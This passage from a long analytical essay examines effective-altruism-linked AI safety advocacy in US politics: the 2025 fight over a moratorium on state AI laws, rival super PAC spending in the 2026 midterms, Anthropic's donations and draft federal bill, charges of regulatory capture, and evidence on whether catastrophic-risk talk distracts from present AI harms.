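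Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, as a teenager, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic assessments of defendants. It later took up catastrophic risk as well. The Stanford Review names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its funders and describes Jaan Tallinn as the founder and current leader of both. This overstates his role at the institute, which he co-founded with several others. By July 2026 Encode was influential enough to help organise the AI company employees' letter calling for a slowdown.

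Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has grown the most. Its co-founder and initial funder, Eric Gastfriend, had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma with no comparable history in the movement. ARI favours federal testing of advanced models, export controls and protections for children, and its concerns go well beyond extinction. In late 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started Public First, which gave the cause its own super PACs.

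The Center for AI Policy made stronger policy demands than the other groups. Its 2024 model bill would have required federal permits for the most dangerous AI systems, close to what many people worried about AI catastrophe say they want. In spring 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations and complained that the main AI safety funders preferred research to advocacy. The group shut down that year. Some of the field's richest donors shared some of its ideas but did not give it enough money to survive.

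Lobbying reports understate the groups' activity. Each quarter, registered organisations estimate what they spent on contacting federal officials and preparing to do so, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The reports generally exclude advertisements that urge the public to call Congress, and they don't name ordinary donors. They can omit spending like ARI's 2026 advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan.

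### The fight over state AI laws

The groups' largest campaign defended states' power to regulate AI. In spring 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The House passed the package by a single vote in May. Congress had no rules for advanced models, so the clause would have blocked state laws without replacing them. That is why groups concerned with catastrophe put so much effort into opposing it, though they might have been expected to prefer one national rule.

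Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the usual 60-vote threshold but allows only provisions that mainly concern federal money. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding, so states that wanted a share of new money would have to suspend their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Hours later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

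Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had reportedly lobbied for the moratorium, and OpenAI had asked the White House earlier that year for federal rules that would override state ones. ARI, Encode and Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was far too blunt. Other opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child safety campaigners and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Governors and attorneys general of a senator's own party matter more to the senator than a nonprofit founded two years earlier. The EA-linked groups were on the winning side, but there is little evidence that the result depended on them.

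The margin also makes the moratorium look weaker than it was. It had passed the House and survived the Senate's procedural review. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, senators had no reason to vote to keep a provision that was going to fail.

Supporters of preemption then turned to the executive branch. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that does not try to be neutral, describes the role of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Sacks co-wrote the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which promoted preemption, and oversaw the legislative framework the administration published in March 2026. In December 2025, after another attempt at preemption had failed in Congress, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project cites a Bloomberg report that the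 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz influenced the order's contents.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court to strike down the law or make the state yield by threatening its funding. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has promoted what he calls "reverse federalism". Companies would support similar bills in large states such as California, New York and Illinois until those bills amounted to a national standard the companies could accept.

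Opponents of preemption had differing demands. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols, and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks accusing the company of using Democratic states to "backdoor" regulation. But Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Carson and Stewart's super PACs, opposes preemption only without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It could therefore accept preemption in exchange for such a standard. The nonprofit also backed Blackburn for governor of Tennessee, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported in February.

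The Great American AI Act draft offered such a trade in 2026, and ARI campaigned against it. ARI's advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not mention the draft's safety provisions. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft but does not think the groups were unreasonable to form their 2025 alliance or to wait for a better offer. Waiting may yet prove right, since Democrats now control Congress. But it is odd that groups founded over the risk of a global catastrophe campaigned against a bill on advanced AI without discussing that risk.

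### Two networks of super PACs

The two AI networks that spent on the 2026 midterms also disagreed mainly over preemption. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Those gifts made up $75 million of the $80.8 million that the writer Molly White's project, Citation Needed, had counted from election filings by late November on its page *Leading the Future*. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't disclose its donors.

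Public First's money is much harder to trace, because most of it passes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that can keep its donors private. When it gives to its own super PACs, their filings list only the group. By the end of September the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.74 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About 94 percent of that came from inside the network, with $15.4 million from Public First Action and $4.05 million from the network's central super PAC. A few people gave under their own names. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports nearly $3.2 million from Amodei and five Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Amodei.

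The networks' totals depend heavily on who is counting.

| | Public First | Leading the Future | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against named federal candidates, from filings | About $26 million | $37.3 million | Transformer, Citation Needed |
| Reported total for the midterms | More than $63 million (its own figure) | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 | NDTV Profit |

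The first figure for Public First adds the Democratic arm's spending up to 1 December to the Republican arm's up to 22 October, so it may be slightly low. The second and third rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two races were still undecided. Leading the Future spent more according to the filings, but Public First spent more by the broader count. These filings leave out general issue advertising, staff and gifts to other committees. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's run for the House, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Those items could explain much of the roughly $37 million gap between Public First's own total and the filings, but outsiders can't check that total.

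### The Bores primary and the races that followed

The two sides fought mostly over the Democratic primary for one Manhattan House seat. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future began spending against him on 10 December 2025. Public First's Democratic arm joined in February and eventually spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what its opponents spent attacking him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

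As in the Flynn race, a very large sum from donors worried about catastrophe failed to elect their candidate. But Bores had a record in office and faced millions in attack advertising, so his defeat is weaker evidence about whether voters resent this kind of help. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, pointed out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent of it.

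| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $15.0 million for Alex Bores (Public First); $8.2 million against him (Leading the Future) | Bores lost |
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic primary | $1.6 million for Rep. Valerie Foushee (Public First) | Foushee won |
| Colorado 8th | $0.6 million against Rep. Gabe Evans, a Republican (Public First) | Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, won |
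| Florida 25th | $0.9 million for Scott Singer, a Republican, and $0.7 million against a Republican rival (Public First); over $0.3 million for Rep. Jared Moskowitz in his Democratic primary (Leading the Future) | Moskowitz beat Singer |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Sen. Darline Graham, a Republican (Leading the Future) | Annie Andrews, a Democrat, won |
| Utah 1st | $1.1 million for Ben McAdams, a Democrat (Leading the Future) | McAdams won |

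The winning side lost some of its own donors over the Bores race. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after objections from OpenAI employees, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Losing the race helped Public First Action raise money. The group said it had raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, taking its total past $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

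Both networks then pulled back. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated from election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spoken of $125 million for the year, and it finished with just over $20 million unspent. Its record of 41 wins in 48 races is weak evidence that its spending changed results, because a super PAC that supports favourites in safe seats will win most of its races whether or not its money has any effect, though the money may buy some goodwill.

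Its biggest bet in a competitive race was on Graham, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Her defeat is hard to attribute to AI money, because Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats that night, and voters in exit polls ranked the economy as their top concern. Republicans backed by Public First, including Singer, also lost. Carson still called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

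Public First has a better case in the House. Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, will both be members, and their expertise may be worth more to the cause than another reliable vote. Leading the Future can't count on every candidate it helped. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, whom it also helped, wants federal guardrails. But Leading the Future has the easier task in Congress, because AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman Jesse Hunt observed, and a network that wants few rules can succeed by stopping bills.

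### Should Anthropic's money count as EA money?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". In early coverage, however, Reuters wrote that the company would spend the money backing candidates, and Bloomberg Government titled its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

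The restriction matters, but the gifts can still support election spending indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. Tax law also bars a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, so the more Public First Action spends on education, the more it can spend on candidates without breaking that rule.

When Public First Action reported raising $80 million in June, Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, a quarter of the total. With its July gift, the company's share would be at most 40 percent, if the group's own figure is right. On these figures, Citation Needed overstates Anthropic's role when it says the company chiefly funds the network. Anthropic is the largest publicly known donor, but most of the remaining money came from donors who have not been publicly identified.

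Applying the four grades of link to the company gives a mixed answer:

| Grade | Does it apply to Anthropic's $40 million? |
|---|---|
| Money | Weakly. Some early investors were EA donors, but the company raises most of its money from ordinary investors and customers |
| Past employment | Partly. Karnofsky and Amodei have such ties, but most staff don't |
| Self-description | No. Both Amodeis disclaim the label |
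| Shared ideas | Yes. The July statement asks for government power to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm |

Counting the $40 million as EA money therefore relies mostly on shared ideas, the weakest grade. Unlike Open Philanthropy's grants, the money comes from a company paying to change its own industry's rules, rules that its competitors would also have to follow. "Corporate money from an EA-linked company" is the more accurate description. Gifts from individual employees would have to be judged donor by donor, since some employees may well be effective altruists giving as they would to any other cause.

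Anthropic's other political money doesn't match Public First's position either. The Stanford Review ranks the company first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign committee for 2025–26. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so such rankings normally combine gifts from employees and from a company's political action committee. Still, Obernolte co-wrote the preemption draft that ARI campaigned against, so these contributions would be strange if the company and the advocacy groups were following one plan.

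### Beside the technology companies

The totals below cover different periods, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | Federal lobbying, 2022 |
| Meta | More than $24 million | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
| Anthropic | $720,000 | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
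| Bankman-Fried | About $40 million | Disclosed political gifts, 2022 elections |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 2026 midterms, its own figure |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 2026 midterms |
| Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC | $166 million | 2026 midterms |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | 2026 midterms |

Five companies spent more on federal lobbying in a single year than Public First says it spent on a whole election. Meta also has more than $65 million in at least four super PACs of its own, according to *Paying for Power* in The Reform Compass, a newsletter hostile to the industry. Both AI networks were minor players in elections as a whole, where Musk spent about seven times as much as Public First.

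But in the narrower contest over AI rules, the sides were close to even in 2026, though they had never been in lobbying. Anthropic accounts for much of the change. Its $40 million in gifts to Public First Action is about 55 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2024, though its lobbying has grown since.

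## Did the network's work favour AI companies?

Anthropic gave $40 million to a campaign to regulate AI, though companies more often pay to avoid regulation. Months before the first gift, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. Other critics had made the same charge against the whole EA-linked network since 2023.

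### The charge at its strongest

Complying with a safety rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If tests, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend about 0.14 percent of its revenue on them, while a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent. Licensing would be harder still on the startup, which would have to satisfy officials before it had anything to sell. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download can't recall copies or supervise how people use them, so a duty to keep control of a model could amount to a ban on open release.

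If the donors who pay the experts proposing these rules also own part of a leading laboratory, the rules would raise the value of the donors' investment, even if the donors and the experts sincerely feared a catastrophe.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later co-financed Leading the Future, made this point in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the bootleggers were AI executives who wanted the government to protect them from startups and open-source rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation that autumn against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

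Sacks focused his criticism on Anthropic, which he blamed for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. By August 2026 he was also attacking the idea of a federal regulator. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers faced no such delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

Critics on the left also thought licensing would favour the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it "concentrates existing monopolies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown agreed that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead. But Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to regulate the systems already in use, while Sacks objected to most of the regulation proposed.

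Most of the critics in the industry had money at stake too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups but also holds shares in OpenAI, so a cartel could have hurt or helped it. LeCun's employer was then giving away its Llama models. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* identifies Sacks as a venture capitalist. Gizmodo conceded that regulatory capture is a real problem but mocked him for worrying about everyone's except his own. Raji and Venkatasubramanian are university researchers with no obvious financial interest, which makes their version of the argument harder to dismiss.

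### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to a laboratory that might help shape policy if very powerful AI arrived soon.

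Open Philanthropy had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who later worked at the AI Safety Institute, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable laboratories largely on the views of its technical advisers, without saying which advisers. From August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures, so outsiders have been less able to spot similar ties in later grants.

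The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence but no shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, but that gave Altman an interest in Moskovitz's business, not the reverse. The movement's place on the board also served OpenAI's commercial interests badly. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had gone to start a competitor. Helen Toner of CSET, who joined that year, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she lost her seat.

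When the Biden administration wrote its chip rules and the 2023 executive order, Moskovitz still held the stake in Anthropic he had bought in 2021. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. According to the Washington Examiner, he did this in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. FTX's stake went to unrelated buyers. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares for $884 million to repay customers, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. They also report that Karnofsky's new job at Anthropic included work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules.

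Since Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, he can't get richer from it, but his philanthropy can. Anthropic's valuation rose from $60 billion in early 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so the stake is probably worth several times the reported figure if the nonprofit has kept it. Donations from Anthropic's staff could matter even more. Many of them say they will give away billions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving, a favourite of the company's executives, to be one of the two main channels for the new money from AI shares. The movement's largest funder therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

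Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Bordelon that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. The 2017 grant page gives his claim some support. It shows that Open Philanthropy disagreed with OpenAI's founders about spreading AI widely, because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. This was four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the investment can't have been the source of Open Philanthropy's caution about open release. The investment could still have made the funder slower to notice when a policy also suited Anthropic.

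### Which firms the rules covered

Levine also replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources and so give smaller ones an advantage. Whether he was right depends on which models each rule covered.

The licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 had no exemption for small companies. It covered both models like GPT-4 and AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so a small firm selling a facial recognition tool could have needed a licence. Raji's objection applies well to this framework. Jeff Alstott's private licensing proposal might have been narrower, but it isn't public.

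The 2023 executive order did better, because its reporting duty started at 10^26 training operations, a level no ordinary startup was near. At 10^15 operations a second, a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 28 million hours, to do that much work. If chips rent for $2 an hour, one training run would cost at least $56 million, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain their top speed. But a fixed number of operations gets cheaper to reach as chips improve. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $14 million after four years. The order let the Commerce Department update the threshold, but without updates it would gradually have covered smaller firms.

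Later rules added a test in dollars.

| Rule | Who fell above the threshold | Companies and investors for it | Companies and investors against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Microsoft welcomed it | Andreessen and LeCun, among others |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train | Anthropic, hesitantly; Elon Musk, who owns xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
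| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | No threshold | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mainly companies with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Anthropic | Trade groups, unless amended |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Anthropic | Few yet on record |

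The EA-linked groups wanted the executive order and both California laws and fought the ban on state laws. In all four cases, most of the largest companies either opposed what the groups wanted or didn't publicly fight for it. Only Anthropic regularly sided with the groups.

The exemptions did protect small companies. California legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid burdening startups, according to a California Assembly analysis. They raised the threshold to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and that startups were among its most important customers. His claim that the law exempts companies below the threshold is slightly overstated, because a smaller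 company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much regulation harms competition. Large restaurant chains probably find it easier to follow food safety rules than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant doesn't require $56 million of computing. But the cost of computing also weakens Sacks's case. Amodei concedes that it tends to concentrate economic power in AI, and it keeps out far more potential competitors than a $10 million compliance bill would.

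### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 is the best test of whether the network's work favoured AI companies, because the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode co-sponsored it and the companies had to take a position. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it, arguing that Congress should handle AI regulation. Altman had asked the Senate for AI licensing 15 months earlier. He may have wanted rules that suited OpenAI better, or he may have found it easy to support regulation that was not about to pass.

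Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom the same day. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain. The company had helped shape the amendments by asking legislators to drop a planned state agency for advanced models and to limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Legislators largely agreed. A year later, according to KQED, Amodei said he'd had "mixed feelings" about the bill because its precise tests would soon have been out of date.

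Anthropic, the laboratory closest to effective altruism, used its influence to weaken an EA-backed bill and then gave it lukewarm support. Companies normally behave this way towards rules that will bind them, and it doesn't look like a plan to impose burdens that only Anthropic could bear.

Newsom's veto message is also evidence against the charge. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected small firms. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

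Open-source developers had a better argument. SB 1047 could have made a company responsible for what others did with a model it had published. Of the large laboratories, Meta was the most worried about this. Legislators narrowed the bill by making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the new version, and by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. A company that sells access through its own servers would still have had an easier time under the bill than one that publishes its models. Levine's answer about small and large firms doesn't address this, because the difference depends on how a company releases its models, not on its size.

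The clearest private interest in the bill belonged to an advocate, Dan Hendrycks, rather than to a laboratory. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety problems. Critics pointed out that the bill's audits could bring Gray Swan customers, and he gave up his stake in July 2024.

SB 53 required less of companies, and legislators dropped an earlier plan for independent audits. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly, and mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats against the law's supporters. Anthropic already published its safety protocols, so SB 53 required little new of Anthropic and obliged its rivals to publish theirs. That may give Anthropic a small advantage over OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not over startups, which the bill exempts. "We don't want to stifle competition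 or even just be accused of stifling competition," Amodei said of the exemption.

### What chip controls did for the laboratories

Export controls help American AI developers because Chinese competitors get fewer of the best chips and American companies don't have to outbid them for a limited supply. OpenAI, Google and Meta gained as much from this as Anthropic did, though none of them campaigned as hard for the controls.

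Chipmakers and cloud companies paid most of the cost of export controls on chips. When the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Microsoft, then OpenAI's most important partner, publicly asked the administration to relax Biden's January 2025 rule because it limited sales to friendly countries. The harm to Nvidia, the AI industry's most valuable company, is evidence against the idea that donors designed the controls to help the industry as a whole.

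By Amodei's account, Anthropic has also given up significant short-term revenue by refusing its services to Chinese-controlled companies, though he gives no figure. He says no other leading AI company refuses them. Export controls can also restrict Anthropic itself, as in June 2026, when the Trump administration used an export control directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. Kahn describes the suspension as temporary.

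The Examiner quotes Senator Cruz's complaint that AI companies were steering Biden's policy "from the inside" to hurt their competitors. That complaint fits chip controls only in part. Anthropic probably benefits from them on balance, but security hawks with no stake in the company wanted the same policy.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence that Anthropic pursues its own interests in Washington is a bill it wrote. In October 2026 Politico revealed that the company had been showing a draft to congressional offices. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, and let outside evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

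Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. It could act only over a foreseeable, imminent danger large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

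Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud and concentrate power in one agency of a friendly government. It also reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

People who share the movement's fears about AI were at least as angry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and found that the draft had stronger preemption and weaker enforcement. He concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, was kinder. He called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" with better terms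 for auditors than the FRONTIER Act, though weaker powers to write rules and shut models down. He also saw a reason for the weaker powers, since a president who disliked one AI company might abuse stronger ones. Anthropic's own model had been restricted four months earlier, which made that worry reasonable but also self-interested.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft only put the company's published framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz's follow-up, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino promising to revise the preemption clause so that states keep a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a company long seen as the safety-minded one in AI was by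 then on the defensive.

The draft doesn't match Sacks's account of Anthropic's strategy. It would put no burden on startups, and companies wouldn't have to wait for approval, because officials would have to go to court to stop a model. If it is regulatory capture, Anthropic would gain from mild federal rules that replace stricter state ones, which is closer to what critics on the left feared.

On 30 November Amodei published another letter, with five sets of proposals for regulating advanced AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says it met a chilly reception outside his company. Two days later Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might "just want regulation to cement their market position". A company could call for regulation out of either worry or self-interest, so the companies' record on actual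 bills is more informative. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly resisted the rules that EA-linked groups wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network worked on behalf of the industry. Anthropic supported several of those rules after helping to make them milder, and its largest philanthropic ally will probably grow richer if Anthropic succeeds. The critics are right about that conflict of interest, and in 2023 they were right about licensing, but no licensing law passed and the rules that did take effect left small companies mostly alone.

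## Did catastrophic risk push present harms off the agenda?

Deborah Raji's objection that licensing would entrench the leading AI companies was part of a broader complaint. She told Bordelon in October 2023 that the network's focus on threats to human survival would steer lawmakers away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and weaker privacy. She called that focus "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing".

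Critics who share this complaint make three claims, which are easy to confuse but don't depend on one another. They say that Congress has little attention to spare for technology and catastrophic risk used it up, and that EA-linked money narrowed the group of people whom officials treat as experts. Some also object to the movement's ethics, which would be a reason to distrust its advice even if it had displaced nothing.

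### Is attention scarce?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that the Biden White House published in October 2022. He warned Bordelon that advocates might get only "one shot" before Congress lost interest in AI. If he was right, a hearing on engineered pandemics would take the place of one on hiring software. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. RAND can hire more analysts to cover both, but the Senate has limited time for hearings.

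The worry that catastrophic risk would draw attention away from present harms is older than Open Philanthropy's network in Washington. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of it in *Nature* in 2016, three years before CSET opened. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, thought that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from more pressing problems. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which the philosophical reply *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

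*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. Critics say that talk of extinction creates hype, attracts investment and gives technology executives a bigger voice, and that these effects distract from present harms. But ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment needn't reduce concern about bias. The step about executives is more plausible, because executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from current harms. They could do this without mentioning extinction, though.

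### An experiment on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news changes what people worry about. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, each of whom took part only once. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

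Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

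If the distraction argument is right, people who read the headlines about existential risk should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

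| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
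| Impact | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but only one of the six is statistically convincing. The negative difference, from May, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the only result that fits the critics' argument. It did not recur in June, which was the better test because the sample was larger and each person rated every statement about each kind of outcome. In May each person rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

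The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Even so, the June participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about as serious. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's press release that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiment doesn't show what happens in Congress. A participant can rate every danger as high, but a committee chair who holds a hearing on one subject can't use that slot for another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to a chair's choice, but they used the ratings to test the distraction argument. They also measured the effect of five headlines in one sitting, whereas legislators have heard from donors, aides, lobbyists and think tanks for years.

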